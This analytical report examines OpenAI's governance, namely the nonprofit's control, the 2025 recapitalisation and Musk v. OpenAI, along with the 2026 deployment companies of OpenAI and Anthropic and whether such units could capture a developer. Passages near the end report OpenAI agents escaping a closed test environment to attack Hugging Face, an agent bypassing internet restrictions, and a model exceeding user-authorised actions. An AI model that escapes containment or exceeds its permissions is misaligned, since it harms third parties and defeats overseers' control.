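It was the board that tried to present everyone else with a fait accompli. The attempt failed because a dismissal is easy to undo if the person wants to return. The board also couldn't pressure the subsidiary by withholding money, since the subsidiary's money came from customers and investors.

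### The plan to end nonprofit control

In March 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make the subsidiary a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would keep shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, but would no longer control the business. Investors had reasons to want the change. For example, the Japanese company SoftBank, which led OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could reduce its commitment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

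The nonprofit's directors didn't stop the plan. Opposition came from outside, including a petition by nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations in April 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had the legal power to intervene. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change its plan. OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

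Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. But the petitioners' concern about the nonprofit's control of the business was justified, because the original plan would have ended it. By September, OpenAI was promising the nonprofit both control and a stake worth more than $100 billion.

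### The recapitalisation of October 2025

The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group. The Foundation received 26 percent of the Group, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

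*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the new structure with the previous one. The table draws on this comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full, at management level | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
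| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus the warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |

The nonprofit traded its claim to the largest possible profits for a bigger share of smaller ones. OpenAI has not disclosed the old caps, but suppose they had limited total capped returns to $1 trillion. If the business eventually earned $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $130 billion under the new terms, up from about $10 billion under the old ones. If it earned $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $780 billion before counting the warrant, down from about $2 trillion. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company,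 according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The Foundation's power over the Group's board comes from special shares, not its 26 percent stake. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can replace them at any time. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted against a removal, its opponents would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares (66.7 of 74 percentage points), which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

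The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) sets out Bonta's conditions. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or weaken the special shares. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights. The Group must give the Foundation staff, research and technology for free, and if the two disagree about how much the mission reasonably requires, the Foundation's board decides. Senior people at the Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

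The most important powers belong to the Safety and Security Committee, which remains part of the Foundation. It can require the Group to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's standards. On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

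These powers are legally strong, but the Foundation can choose to give up its special shares. The powers also depend on the directors' willingness to use them. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, and put him on the safety committee.

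That still left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. They include two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) treats their appointments as a sign that the company is preparing to go public, possibly in 2027. Both men's companies are OpenAI customers. The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to want fast growth, and Not For Private Gain fears this could bias the safety committee. Because the Foundation and the company share so many interests, they will have few disputes that could show which of them is in control.

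### What Musk v. OpenAI added

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft over OpenAI's shift towards profit. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), so the verdict did not depend on the events of November 2023. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, although the judge said there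 was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. He also said that the board had rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced. The weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but Sutskever opposed the idea.

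Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the parent still has some control. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. The two formal requests count against a claim by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

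But Kolter also said that nobody pushed back. If the Group's managers thought the delays were sensible, the committee did not have to overrule them. Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or how much they hurt the Group's business. A three-month delay while a rival released its own model would be strong evidence of the committee's control, but a week's wait for more test results would be a small concession.

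Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the Foundation depends heavily on the Group's own people for safety work. He wasn't denying the committee's powers, since the question was about research staff.

The case also revealed financial ties that may weaken the directors' independence. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. Such interests could make directors reluctant to slow the Group down, even if nobody there pressured them.

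### The safety committee and the Hugging Face attack

A committee can't halt something it doesn't know about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

There had been earlier warnings. *Not For Private Gain* reports that OpenAI's researchers dated the agents' unauthorised message board to 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings, though the committee was to oversee the company's later investigation.

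In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the parent may be unlikely to be well informed. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. But OpenAI's own managers also missed the significance of what they saw, so the attack is better evidence of poor monitoring than of a subsidiary hiding information from its parent.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him describing an OpenAI culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegations are untested. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.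 Bonta is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, so a ruling may not settle whether the Foundation has used its powers properly.

### Capture or a badly handled dismissal

On one reading, the subsidiary captured its parent in November 2023. The two sides openly disagreed, and the parent gave way on who would sit on its own board, a matter far outside the subsidiary's remit. Refusing would have meant losing nearly everything the nonprofit controlled. A year later, the new board proposed to give up control altogether, and it changed course only because the attorneys general intervened.

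The other reading is that four directors misjudged a dismissal. They gave no convincing reason, didn't prepare the company's main investor and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A board with better evidence and a successor the staff accepted might have succeeded. The dispute was also about one man, and the nonprofit kept its legal powers afterwards.

The board's mistakes explain why so many employees turned against it so quickly, but not why three directors lost their seats. A parent with secure control can usually survive a clumsy dismissal, because most of the staff will stay while it finds a replacement. OpenAI's board couldn't rely on that, so the first reading seems right about those five days.

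The case for lasting capture is weaker, because the parent clearly gave way only once, in November 2023. The 2024 plan may have been a second instance, but no director is known to have opposed it, so it is equally possible that the parent's new directors agreed with the subsidiary. Since then the Foundation has kept the power to replace the Group's directors and has delayed models at least twice. It owes much of that power to two state officials whom neither the subsidiary's staff nor its investors could dismiss.

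OpenAI's subsidiary was also far larger than its parent. The subsidiary earned all the revenue and had about 770 employees, who had an alternative employer, while the parent had a board of four. The case shows how a parent can lose control by depending on its subsidiary, but not how a small unit can gain leverage over a large organisation. It is therefore a poor precedent for the OpenAI Deployment Company, whose parent has its own products, researchers and income.

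## The deployment companies that OpenAI and Anthropic set up in 2026

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026. In July its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a similar firm called Ode with Anthropic. A *deployment company* of this kind is a separate firm, backed by an AI developer and outside investors, that builds systems on the developer's models inside client organisations.

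### From diagnosis to a working system

OpenAI (2026) describes a typical engagement. The company's engineers first look for where AI could be most useful to the client, then choose a few workflows with the client's managers and staff. Next, they work inside the organisation to build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls.

Suppose an insurer calls in the engineers because it takes too long to process claims. They find that the staff spend most of their time on small claims for water damage, copying details from emails into a database and checking them against the policy. The head of claims agrees to start with this task. The engineers give a model access to the emails and the policies, write instructions for it, and try it on 1,000 old claims. It reaches the same decision as the staff in 940 of them. Some of the other 60 are the staff's mistakes,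 and the engineers work on the rest. The insurer then lets the system pay claims below £500 by itself, while a person checks anything larger.

*Forward deployed engineers* do this work. Exame's *OpenAI cria joint venture para implementar ChatGPT na rotinas de empresas* (2026) traces the approach to the software company Palantir, which made it popular. By the end of the job, the engineers know a lot about how the insurer handles claims, and the insurer has a system that its own staff probably couldn't have built. The insurer could switch to another developer's model, but someone would have to test everything again.

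Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy when it launched the Deployment Company, built a player-support agent for the game studio Supercell in twelve weeks. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Enterprise AI Deployment Venture* (2026), the agent serves 110 million users and cut the cost of each support request by about 90 percent. OpenAI and Tomoro supplied the cost figure, and nobody has independently verified it.

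### Why the developers wanted separate firms

Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in a message to sales staff that the Financial Times obtained that the main obstacle for companies adopting AI was putting it to use, not the quality of the models. If she is right, a developer can sell more by sending engineers to customers than by slightly improving its models.

But this takes a lot of engineers. If each engagement needs five of them for three months, a staff of 150 could complete about 120 a year, and would need almost 17 years to serve the 2,000 or more businesses that the Deployment Company's partners sponsor.

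OpenAI could have hired the engineers itself, but it says it set up a standalone unit because the work needs its own operating model, pace and customer focus. A separate company can also raise money from outside investors without giving them shares in OpenAI, and use that money to buy firms that already employ the engineers it needs.

The investors also bring customers. Many of the investors are private equity firms, which buy companies, try to improve them and later sell them. These firms can send the deployment company to the businesses they own, and they have experience of getting those businesses to change how they work. Tech Times calls these businesses a captive customer base, though OpenAI says only that its partners sponsor them, not that they have agreed to buy anything.

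The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested, although they sell similar services. According to the news site Axios, as cited by Tech Times, they may want an early look at OpenAI's plans, or OpenAI may have persuaded them to help fund a business that would replace them. The day after the launch, an index of Indian technology services companies fell 3 percent, which suggests that some shareholders feared the competition. However, these shares had been falling since late 2024, so the launch may not have been the main cause.

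### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it. The company has 19 outside partners, and OpenAI's announcement names 15 of them. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leaders. The others include Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and the bank BBVA.

The company started with more than $4 billion of investment, which it plans to spend on its own growth and on buying other firms. Its first purchase was Tomoro, which began in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI and whose clients include the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. OpenAI expected Tomoro to bring about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists once regulators approved the sale.

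Some of the other staff come from OpenAI. Exame, relaying an April report in the Financial Times, names Brad Lightcap, who had been OpenAI's chief operating officer until shortly before, as the head of the new company. The company had already hired dozens of people, and OpenAI planned to lend it more staff.

OpenAI calls the Deployment Company both a "standalone business unit" and "an extension of OpenAI". OpenAI promises to keep clients closely connected to its research and product teams, so that engineers can build for capabilities that its models don't have yet. The engineers would need to know something about upcoming capabilities to do this well. OpenAI hasn't said whether they can use models before release, but a general idea of its plans might be enough for most of the work.

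OpenAI also expects the Deployment Company and its partners to learn from clients which solutions work in many industries, and to bring those lessons to other clients. The Deployment Company may therefore learn what frustrates businesses about the models before OpenAI's researchers do.

### What the press reported about the terms

Press reports add several terms that OpenAI left out of its announcement, most importantly that OpenAI has super-voting shares, that investors are guaranteed a return of 17.5 percent a year, and that their profits are capped. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* attributes the first two to the Financial Times and notes that Reuters couldn't confirm them. Tech Times reports all three and says the guarantee lasts five years.

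Super-voting shares would matter little at first. Tech Times puts the outside investment at roughly $4 billion and the company's value before it at $10 billion. If OpenAI owned everything before the outsiders came in, they would have a little under 30 percent, and OpenAI would have a comfortable majority even with one vote per share. The extra votes would help later, if the company issued new shares to raise money or pay for acquisitions. Suppose each of OpenAI's shares had ten votes and all the others had one. OpenAI would then keep a majority of the votes until its stake fell to about 9 percent. (The real number of votes per share isn't in these reports.)

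The guarantee could be expensive. If it covered the full $4 billion and compounded every year, the investors would be due

$$4 \times 1.175^5 \approx 8.96$$

billion dollars after five years. If their stake were worth only $6 billion by then, someone would owe them almost $3 billion. The reports don't make clear whether that would be OpenAI or the Deployment Company, which makes a large difference to how much the promise is worth. The sum may also be smaller, because The Decoder mentions the guarantee only for the private equity investors. Exame's account reads as though OpenAI itself receives the 17.5 percent, but this is probably a misreading of the same Financial Times story.

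A cap on profits makes the investors' position more like a lender's. They would lose less if the company did badly and gain less if it did very well, and OpenAI would presumably keep most of what was left over. But 17.5 percent is a very high rate for a loan. Anthropic's junior debt was yielding around 8.5 percent in the autumn of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that OpenAI was paying for more than the use of the investors' money. The investors may have wanted a premium for bringing their own companies as customers, or doubted that the new firm could keep its promise.

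OpenAI reportedly put in $500 million of its own, with an option to add another $1 billion. (The Decoder describes an option to add up to $1.5 billion, which may be the total.)

### Ode with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own venture with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman in May, and the three companies named it Ode in July. Both partners are investment firms. Blackstone manages over $1.3 trillion, and Hellman & Friedman says it managed over $115 billion at the end of 2025. The launch announcement, reproduced in Investing News Network's *Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman Introduce Ode with Anthropic* (2026), lists six more investors: Goldman Sachs, General Atlantic, Leonard Green & Partners, Apollo, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture would be worth $1.5 billion.

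Goldman Sachs is therefore an investor in both deployment companies. It was also one of the banks that managed Anthropic's public share sale in November.

Ode grew out of Fractional AI, an applied AI firm that the venture acquired in May. Fractional AI's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, were its chief executive and chief technology officer and now hold the same jobs at Ode. Some of Ode's engineers came from Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly chose one of its own senior executives to run its deployment company, but Ode's leaders came from outside Anthropic and may feel less loyal to it than an insider would.

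Anthropic and its partners call Ode a "standalone company". OpenAI stressed that it owns and controls its deployment company, but Anthropic made no such statement about Ode. That may mean Anthropic has only a minority stake, though it could control Ode without saying so.

Ode is meant for mid-size companies. Garvan Doyle, who leads Anthropic's forward deployed engineers in the Americas, described Ode as an addition to a growing group of partners that help businesses use Claude. So Anthropic can also reach clients through its own engineers and other firms. OpenAI has similar alternatives, including in-house deployment teams and alliances with the consultancies BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini.

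In the table, "not stated" means that the term appears neither in the company's launch announcement nor in the press reports above.

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI has a majority | Anthropic and eight investment firms; size of stakes not stated |
| Votes | OpenAI has control, reportedly through super-voting shares | Not stated |
| Board | Not stated | Not stated |
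| Capital | More than $4 billion | Reportedly $1.5 billion |
| Obligations to investors | Reportedly at least 17.5 percent a year for five years, with a cap on profits | Not stated |
| Staff | About 150 from Tomoro, plus new hires and people on loan from OpenAI | Fractional AI's team and engineers from Anthropic; number not stated |
| Customers | Large organisations, including businesses that its investors own | Mid-size companies |
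| Access to unreleased models | Not stated, but OpenAI promises close contact with its research teams | Not stated |

Ode is small next to Anthropic. Ode's reported capital is $1.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), or about $1.5 billion every eight days.

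### Who controls Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It amended the filing several times, most recently on 17 November in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). It set the price at $83 a share the next day (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on 19 November. The original filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), sets out who can vote on what.

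| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
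| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold a majority of the votes for the other three.

The founders' 50.1 percent gives them all the voting power on ordinary matters, as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, and leaves the other shareholders with none despite their 49.9 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so presumably any four of the seven can decide.

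When Ode launched, Anthropic described itself as "controlled by a Long-Term Benefit Trust". The trust controls the board but has no say in the other matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then still elect most of the board, and no other group would have a guaranteed majority of the votes.

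### Who decides whether to release a model

The trust doesn't run Anthropic day to day, so it influences a release mainly through the directors it chooses. Senior managers make the release decision under a published safety policy. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its dangerous capabilities. If they wanted to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The trust could therefore object before a release, but it had no vote on it.

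OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own experts, reviews a model's tests and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the Foundation's safety committee oversees the decision.

Both documents are older than the deployment companies, so neither could have included a role for them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and some of these details may have changed. But neither developer said at launch that its deployment company would have a part in release decisions, and it would be odd to leave that out when clients and investors would want to know.

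Rules like these give chief executives a lot of discretion, so their intentions matter. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But based on the filing, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

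Anthropic has a strong financial reason to release models that sell, whatever Ode wants. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

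Deployment engineers do make some decisions about safety, but only after the developer has decided which models clients can use and which safeguards are built into them. The engineers and the client then decide what a model can access and what it can do without human approval. In the insurer's case, they let the model read customers' emails and set the limit for automatic payments at £500. If they had set the limit at £50,000, the same model with the same built-in safeguards could have done much more damage.

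## Whether a deployment company could come to control an AI developer

The Deployment Company would control OpenAI only if it repeatedly got its way when the two disagreed, including on matters outside its remit, such as release dates and safeguards. An engineer's power to set an insurer's payment limit falls far short of that. There seems to be no published analysis of whether the five mechanisms could lead to such control, so the assessment here is this report's own inference. It relies on launch terms, press reports and what the developers did in 2026, because both deployment companies are less than a year old.

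### What the engineers know about clients

The engineers learn things about clients that OpenAI's researchers can't easily find out. For example, staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says an OpenAI engineer then showed them a different design in which some AI agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent. An engineer who has done this at several banks will know which of a model's weaknesses cost banks the most.

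Such knowledge could affect a new model's release date by changing estimates of what a delay would cost, though it doesn't help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff want two more months of tests, and the Deployment Company warns that 30 large clients will leave if the model is late. If OpenAI's managers can't check the warning, they may shorten the tests.

They can probably check it, though. OpenAI has its own team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers, which Arnaud Fournier led before he became the Deployment Company's chief technology officer. It is also putting $150 million into a network of consultancies, which have their own contacts with clients. In the earlier example, one honest second source cut the unit's share of the choices from 65 percent to about 30 percent. A manager could also phone some of the 30 clients.

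OpenAI's internal papers could provide evidence of this mechanism if they showed that OpenAI brought several releases forward because of Deployment Company forecasts that nobody else had checked and that later proved exaggerated.

### Whether OpenAI could manage without them

Good engineers are scarce. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that private equity firms and AI developers are still working out how to hire enough of them for these ventures. The Deployment Company has bought a second firm, Northslope, and now has several hundred engineers. A client usually gets one to five of them, for a few months to several years, so very few people may understand how a particular system works.

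But OpenAI can reach clients in other ways. It sells its models directly and through consultancies, and other software companies build them into their products. Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, reports that OpenAI has also been hiring sales managers from SpaceX's AI businesses.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can help create another deployment company quickly. In November 2026, four months after Ode's launch, *New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe* (2026) announced that Hg, an investment firm with about 60 businesses, would back a new company for Europe with money from Anthropic. The new company will be independent, and its forward deployed engineers will build on Claude. If Ode became difficult, Anthropic could send some clients elsewhere.

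OpenAI's possible loss from refusing the Deployment Company's demands also looks small. Suppose the company's clients bring OpenAI $3 billion a year, and OpenAI could keep $2.4 billion of that through its other channels. Refusing would then put $0.6 billion a year at risk. The Deployment Company would lose most of its business without OpenAI's models and the computing power that runs them. Its engineers know how to install a rival's models, but OpenAI owns a majority of the company and could forbid it, so they would have to resign first.

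This could change if OpenAI let its own team shrink. Some of its engineers are going to the Deployment Company on temporary loan. If the loans became permanent and OpenAI didn't hire replacements, it would become dependent in the way Pereira and colleagues described, because it would have lost the people who could take the work back. Another warning sign would be the Deployment Company gaining an exclusive right to serve certain industries. The best evidence of actual leverage would be OpenAI making a concession on something other than deployment after the Deployment Company's engineers had threatened to leave or slow their work.

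### Promises that make a safeguard costly

The Deployment Company can't release a model without permission, because OpenAI holds the models. But it could make promises to clients that would be expensive for OpenAI to break.

Suppose OpenAI is considering a safeguard that makes its agents stop more often for human approval. OpenAI values the reduction in risk at 8 and expects to lose 3 in sales, so it would adopt the safeguard. But the Deployment Company has already promised 200 clients that their systems will run overnight without anyone present, and breaking those promises would cost another 6 in refunds and penalties. The total cost is now 9, more than the 8 it gains, so OpenAI drops the safeguard.

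The separate company makes this less likely. If OpenAI owns 71 percent of the Deployment Company, as it would on the reported valuation, it bears about 4.3 of the 6 and the outside investors bear the rest. OpenAI's total cost is then 7.3, and it still adopts the safeguard. (OpenAI might also lose the clients' trust, and its shareholding does nothing to limit that loss.) A developer with a minority stake would bear even less of the penalties.

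According to The Information, Ode is pushing for clients to pay by results. This would give Ode's managers a stronger interest in Anthropic's release dates. If Ode is paid only when a system works, a better model that arrives three months late may delay its payment by three months, while a firm that charges by the hour would lose little. Anthropic, however, would have no more reason to listen to Ode's managers than before.

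A developer can guard against such promises by reading the contracts before anyone signs them. The mechanism would be at work if OpenAI or Anthropic more than once postponed a safeguard because of commitments it had not approved.

### Investors who are also customers

Neither deployment company is known to have a seat or a vote in its developer's institutions. OpenAI has voting control of the Deployment Company. Anthropic had tried to keep any outside investor from becoming too powerful. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that no venture capital firm owned more than 2 percent of the company before the public share sale, and that this was deliberate.

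The investors' leverage over OpenAI comes mainly from being customers. A private equity firm that owns 100 businesses could threaten to move all of them from OpenAI's models to Claude. It could make this threat without investing in the Deployment Company, but the investment gives it regular contact with OpenAI and perhaps some privileges. In March 2026, The Tech Portal's *OpenAI is reportedly offering 17.5% guaranteed returns to attract private equity investment* cited a Reuters report that investors would get early access to OpenAI's newest tools. The Hans India's *OpenAI Woos Private Equity with 17.5% Returns and Early AI Access* adds that at least two firms turned the offer down. Both articles describe an offer still under negotiation, so the final agreement may not include early access.

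These investors might not press for faster releases. Their returns have a guaranteed minimum and their profits are capped, so they gain little as shareholders from extra growth. As business owners, they would like better models sooner, but they would also pay for the damage if an agent mistakenly emptied a bank account. Some doubted whether the shares were worth having, because they could buy OpenAI's tools as ordinary customers.

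A board seat at OpenAI for the Deployment Company or one of its investors would be the clearest sign of this mechanism. A contractual right to early access would also be evidence of it if OpenAI had to honour that right over its safety staff's objections.

### The weight of the guarantee

The guaranteed return could give OpenAI a financial reason to give in. A 17.5 percent return on $4 billion is $0.7 billion a year. The table is based on two uncertain assumptions, that the guarantee covers the whole $4 billion and that OpenAI itself would have to pay.

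| OpenAI's finances | Amount per year | $0.7 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring revenue reported in September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | 1.0 percent |
| Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | About $40 billion | 1.8 percent |
| Third-quarter operating loss, multiplied by four | About $44 billion | 1.6 percent |

Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* cites unnamed sources for the $70 billion. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian article, cites the Wall Street Journal for the quarterly figures. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, because three months at the higher rate would bring in $17.5 billion, and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. Recurring revenue usually projects the latest sales over a full year, so it exceeds actual revenue when a company is growing. That may not explain the whole gap, and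 the lower figure is safer to use.

If the return compounds and the investors take nothing out for five years, about $9 billion would then be due, or 13 percent of one year's revenue at the higher figure and 22 percent at the lower one. OpenAI could probably find the money, since according to Sostav it had just raised $11 billion in the first part of a funding round.

OpenAI could bear the cost even if it never had to make a payment. The Hans India reports that the investors would get preferred equity, which usually entitles its holders to payment before ordinary shareholders. Suppose the Deployment Company starts out worth $14 billion, with OpenAI owning $10 billion of it, and is worth the same after five years. The investors would take $9 billion and leave OpenAI with $5 billion. If the investors held ordinary shares instead, their stake would be worth $9 billion only if the whole company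 were worth about $31 billion.

The guarantee is a much heavier burden for the Deployment Company. With 500 engineers, it would need a profit of $1.4 million per engineer to earn $0.7 billion a year. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to ask for early access to models and fewer restrictions, but OpenAI has only a weak financial reason to agree. The guarantee might matter more to OpenAI just before a public share sale, when a failure to pay could frighten other investors. If OpenAI's managers cited the guarantee when overruling a request for more testing, that would be evidence of control.

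### People moving between the companies

So far, people have mostly moved from OpenAI to the Deployment Company, including Fournier and Brad Lightcap, who reportedly heads it. They know whom to call at OpenAI, so they may get a hearing that an outsider wouldn't. But OpenAI chose them, and they may think much as its other managers do, in which case the two companies will rarely disagree.

The Deployment Company could gain control through its alumni only if many of them moved to OpenAI. In the earlier model, a unit's alumni ended up with only 17 percent of the posts even when they chose old colleagues as their successors half the time. OpenAI also recruits commercial managers from rivals, as Arroyo's report shows, so the Deployment Company is only one of several sources.

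However, one former Deployment Company manager in the group that reviews OpenAI's safety tests could affect a release more than ten in sales. The sign to look for would be alumni in such influential posts repeatedly siding with the Deployment Company against their new colleagues.

Together, these mechanisms give the Deployment Company some influence over what OpenAI builds for businesses, but little over anything else. Ode probably has less influence because it is small and Anthropic has other partners. Promises to clients seem the most likely way for such a unit to gain wider influence, because they can accumulate without anyone deciding to give it more power.

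### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI gave up or postponed revenue several times in 2026 because of safety problems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) meant for its next products for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

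In September an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users had authorised. Businesses would presumably have paid for the model, so the decision is the best evidence that OpenAI can refuse revenue.

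The cost of the decision is unknown, and OpenAI still had other products to sell. OpenAI's *Recent news* lists the release of GPT-6 to all users on 7 October and of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Public anger over the Hugging Face attack also made caution easier to justify. Delaying a model over a danger that nobody outside the company knew about would have been a harder test.

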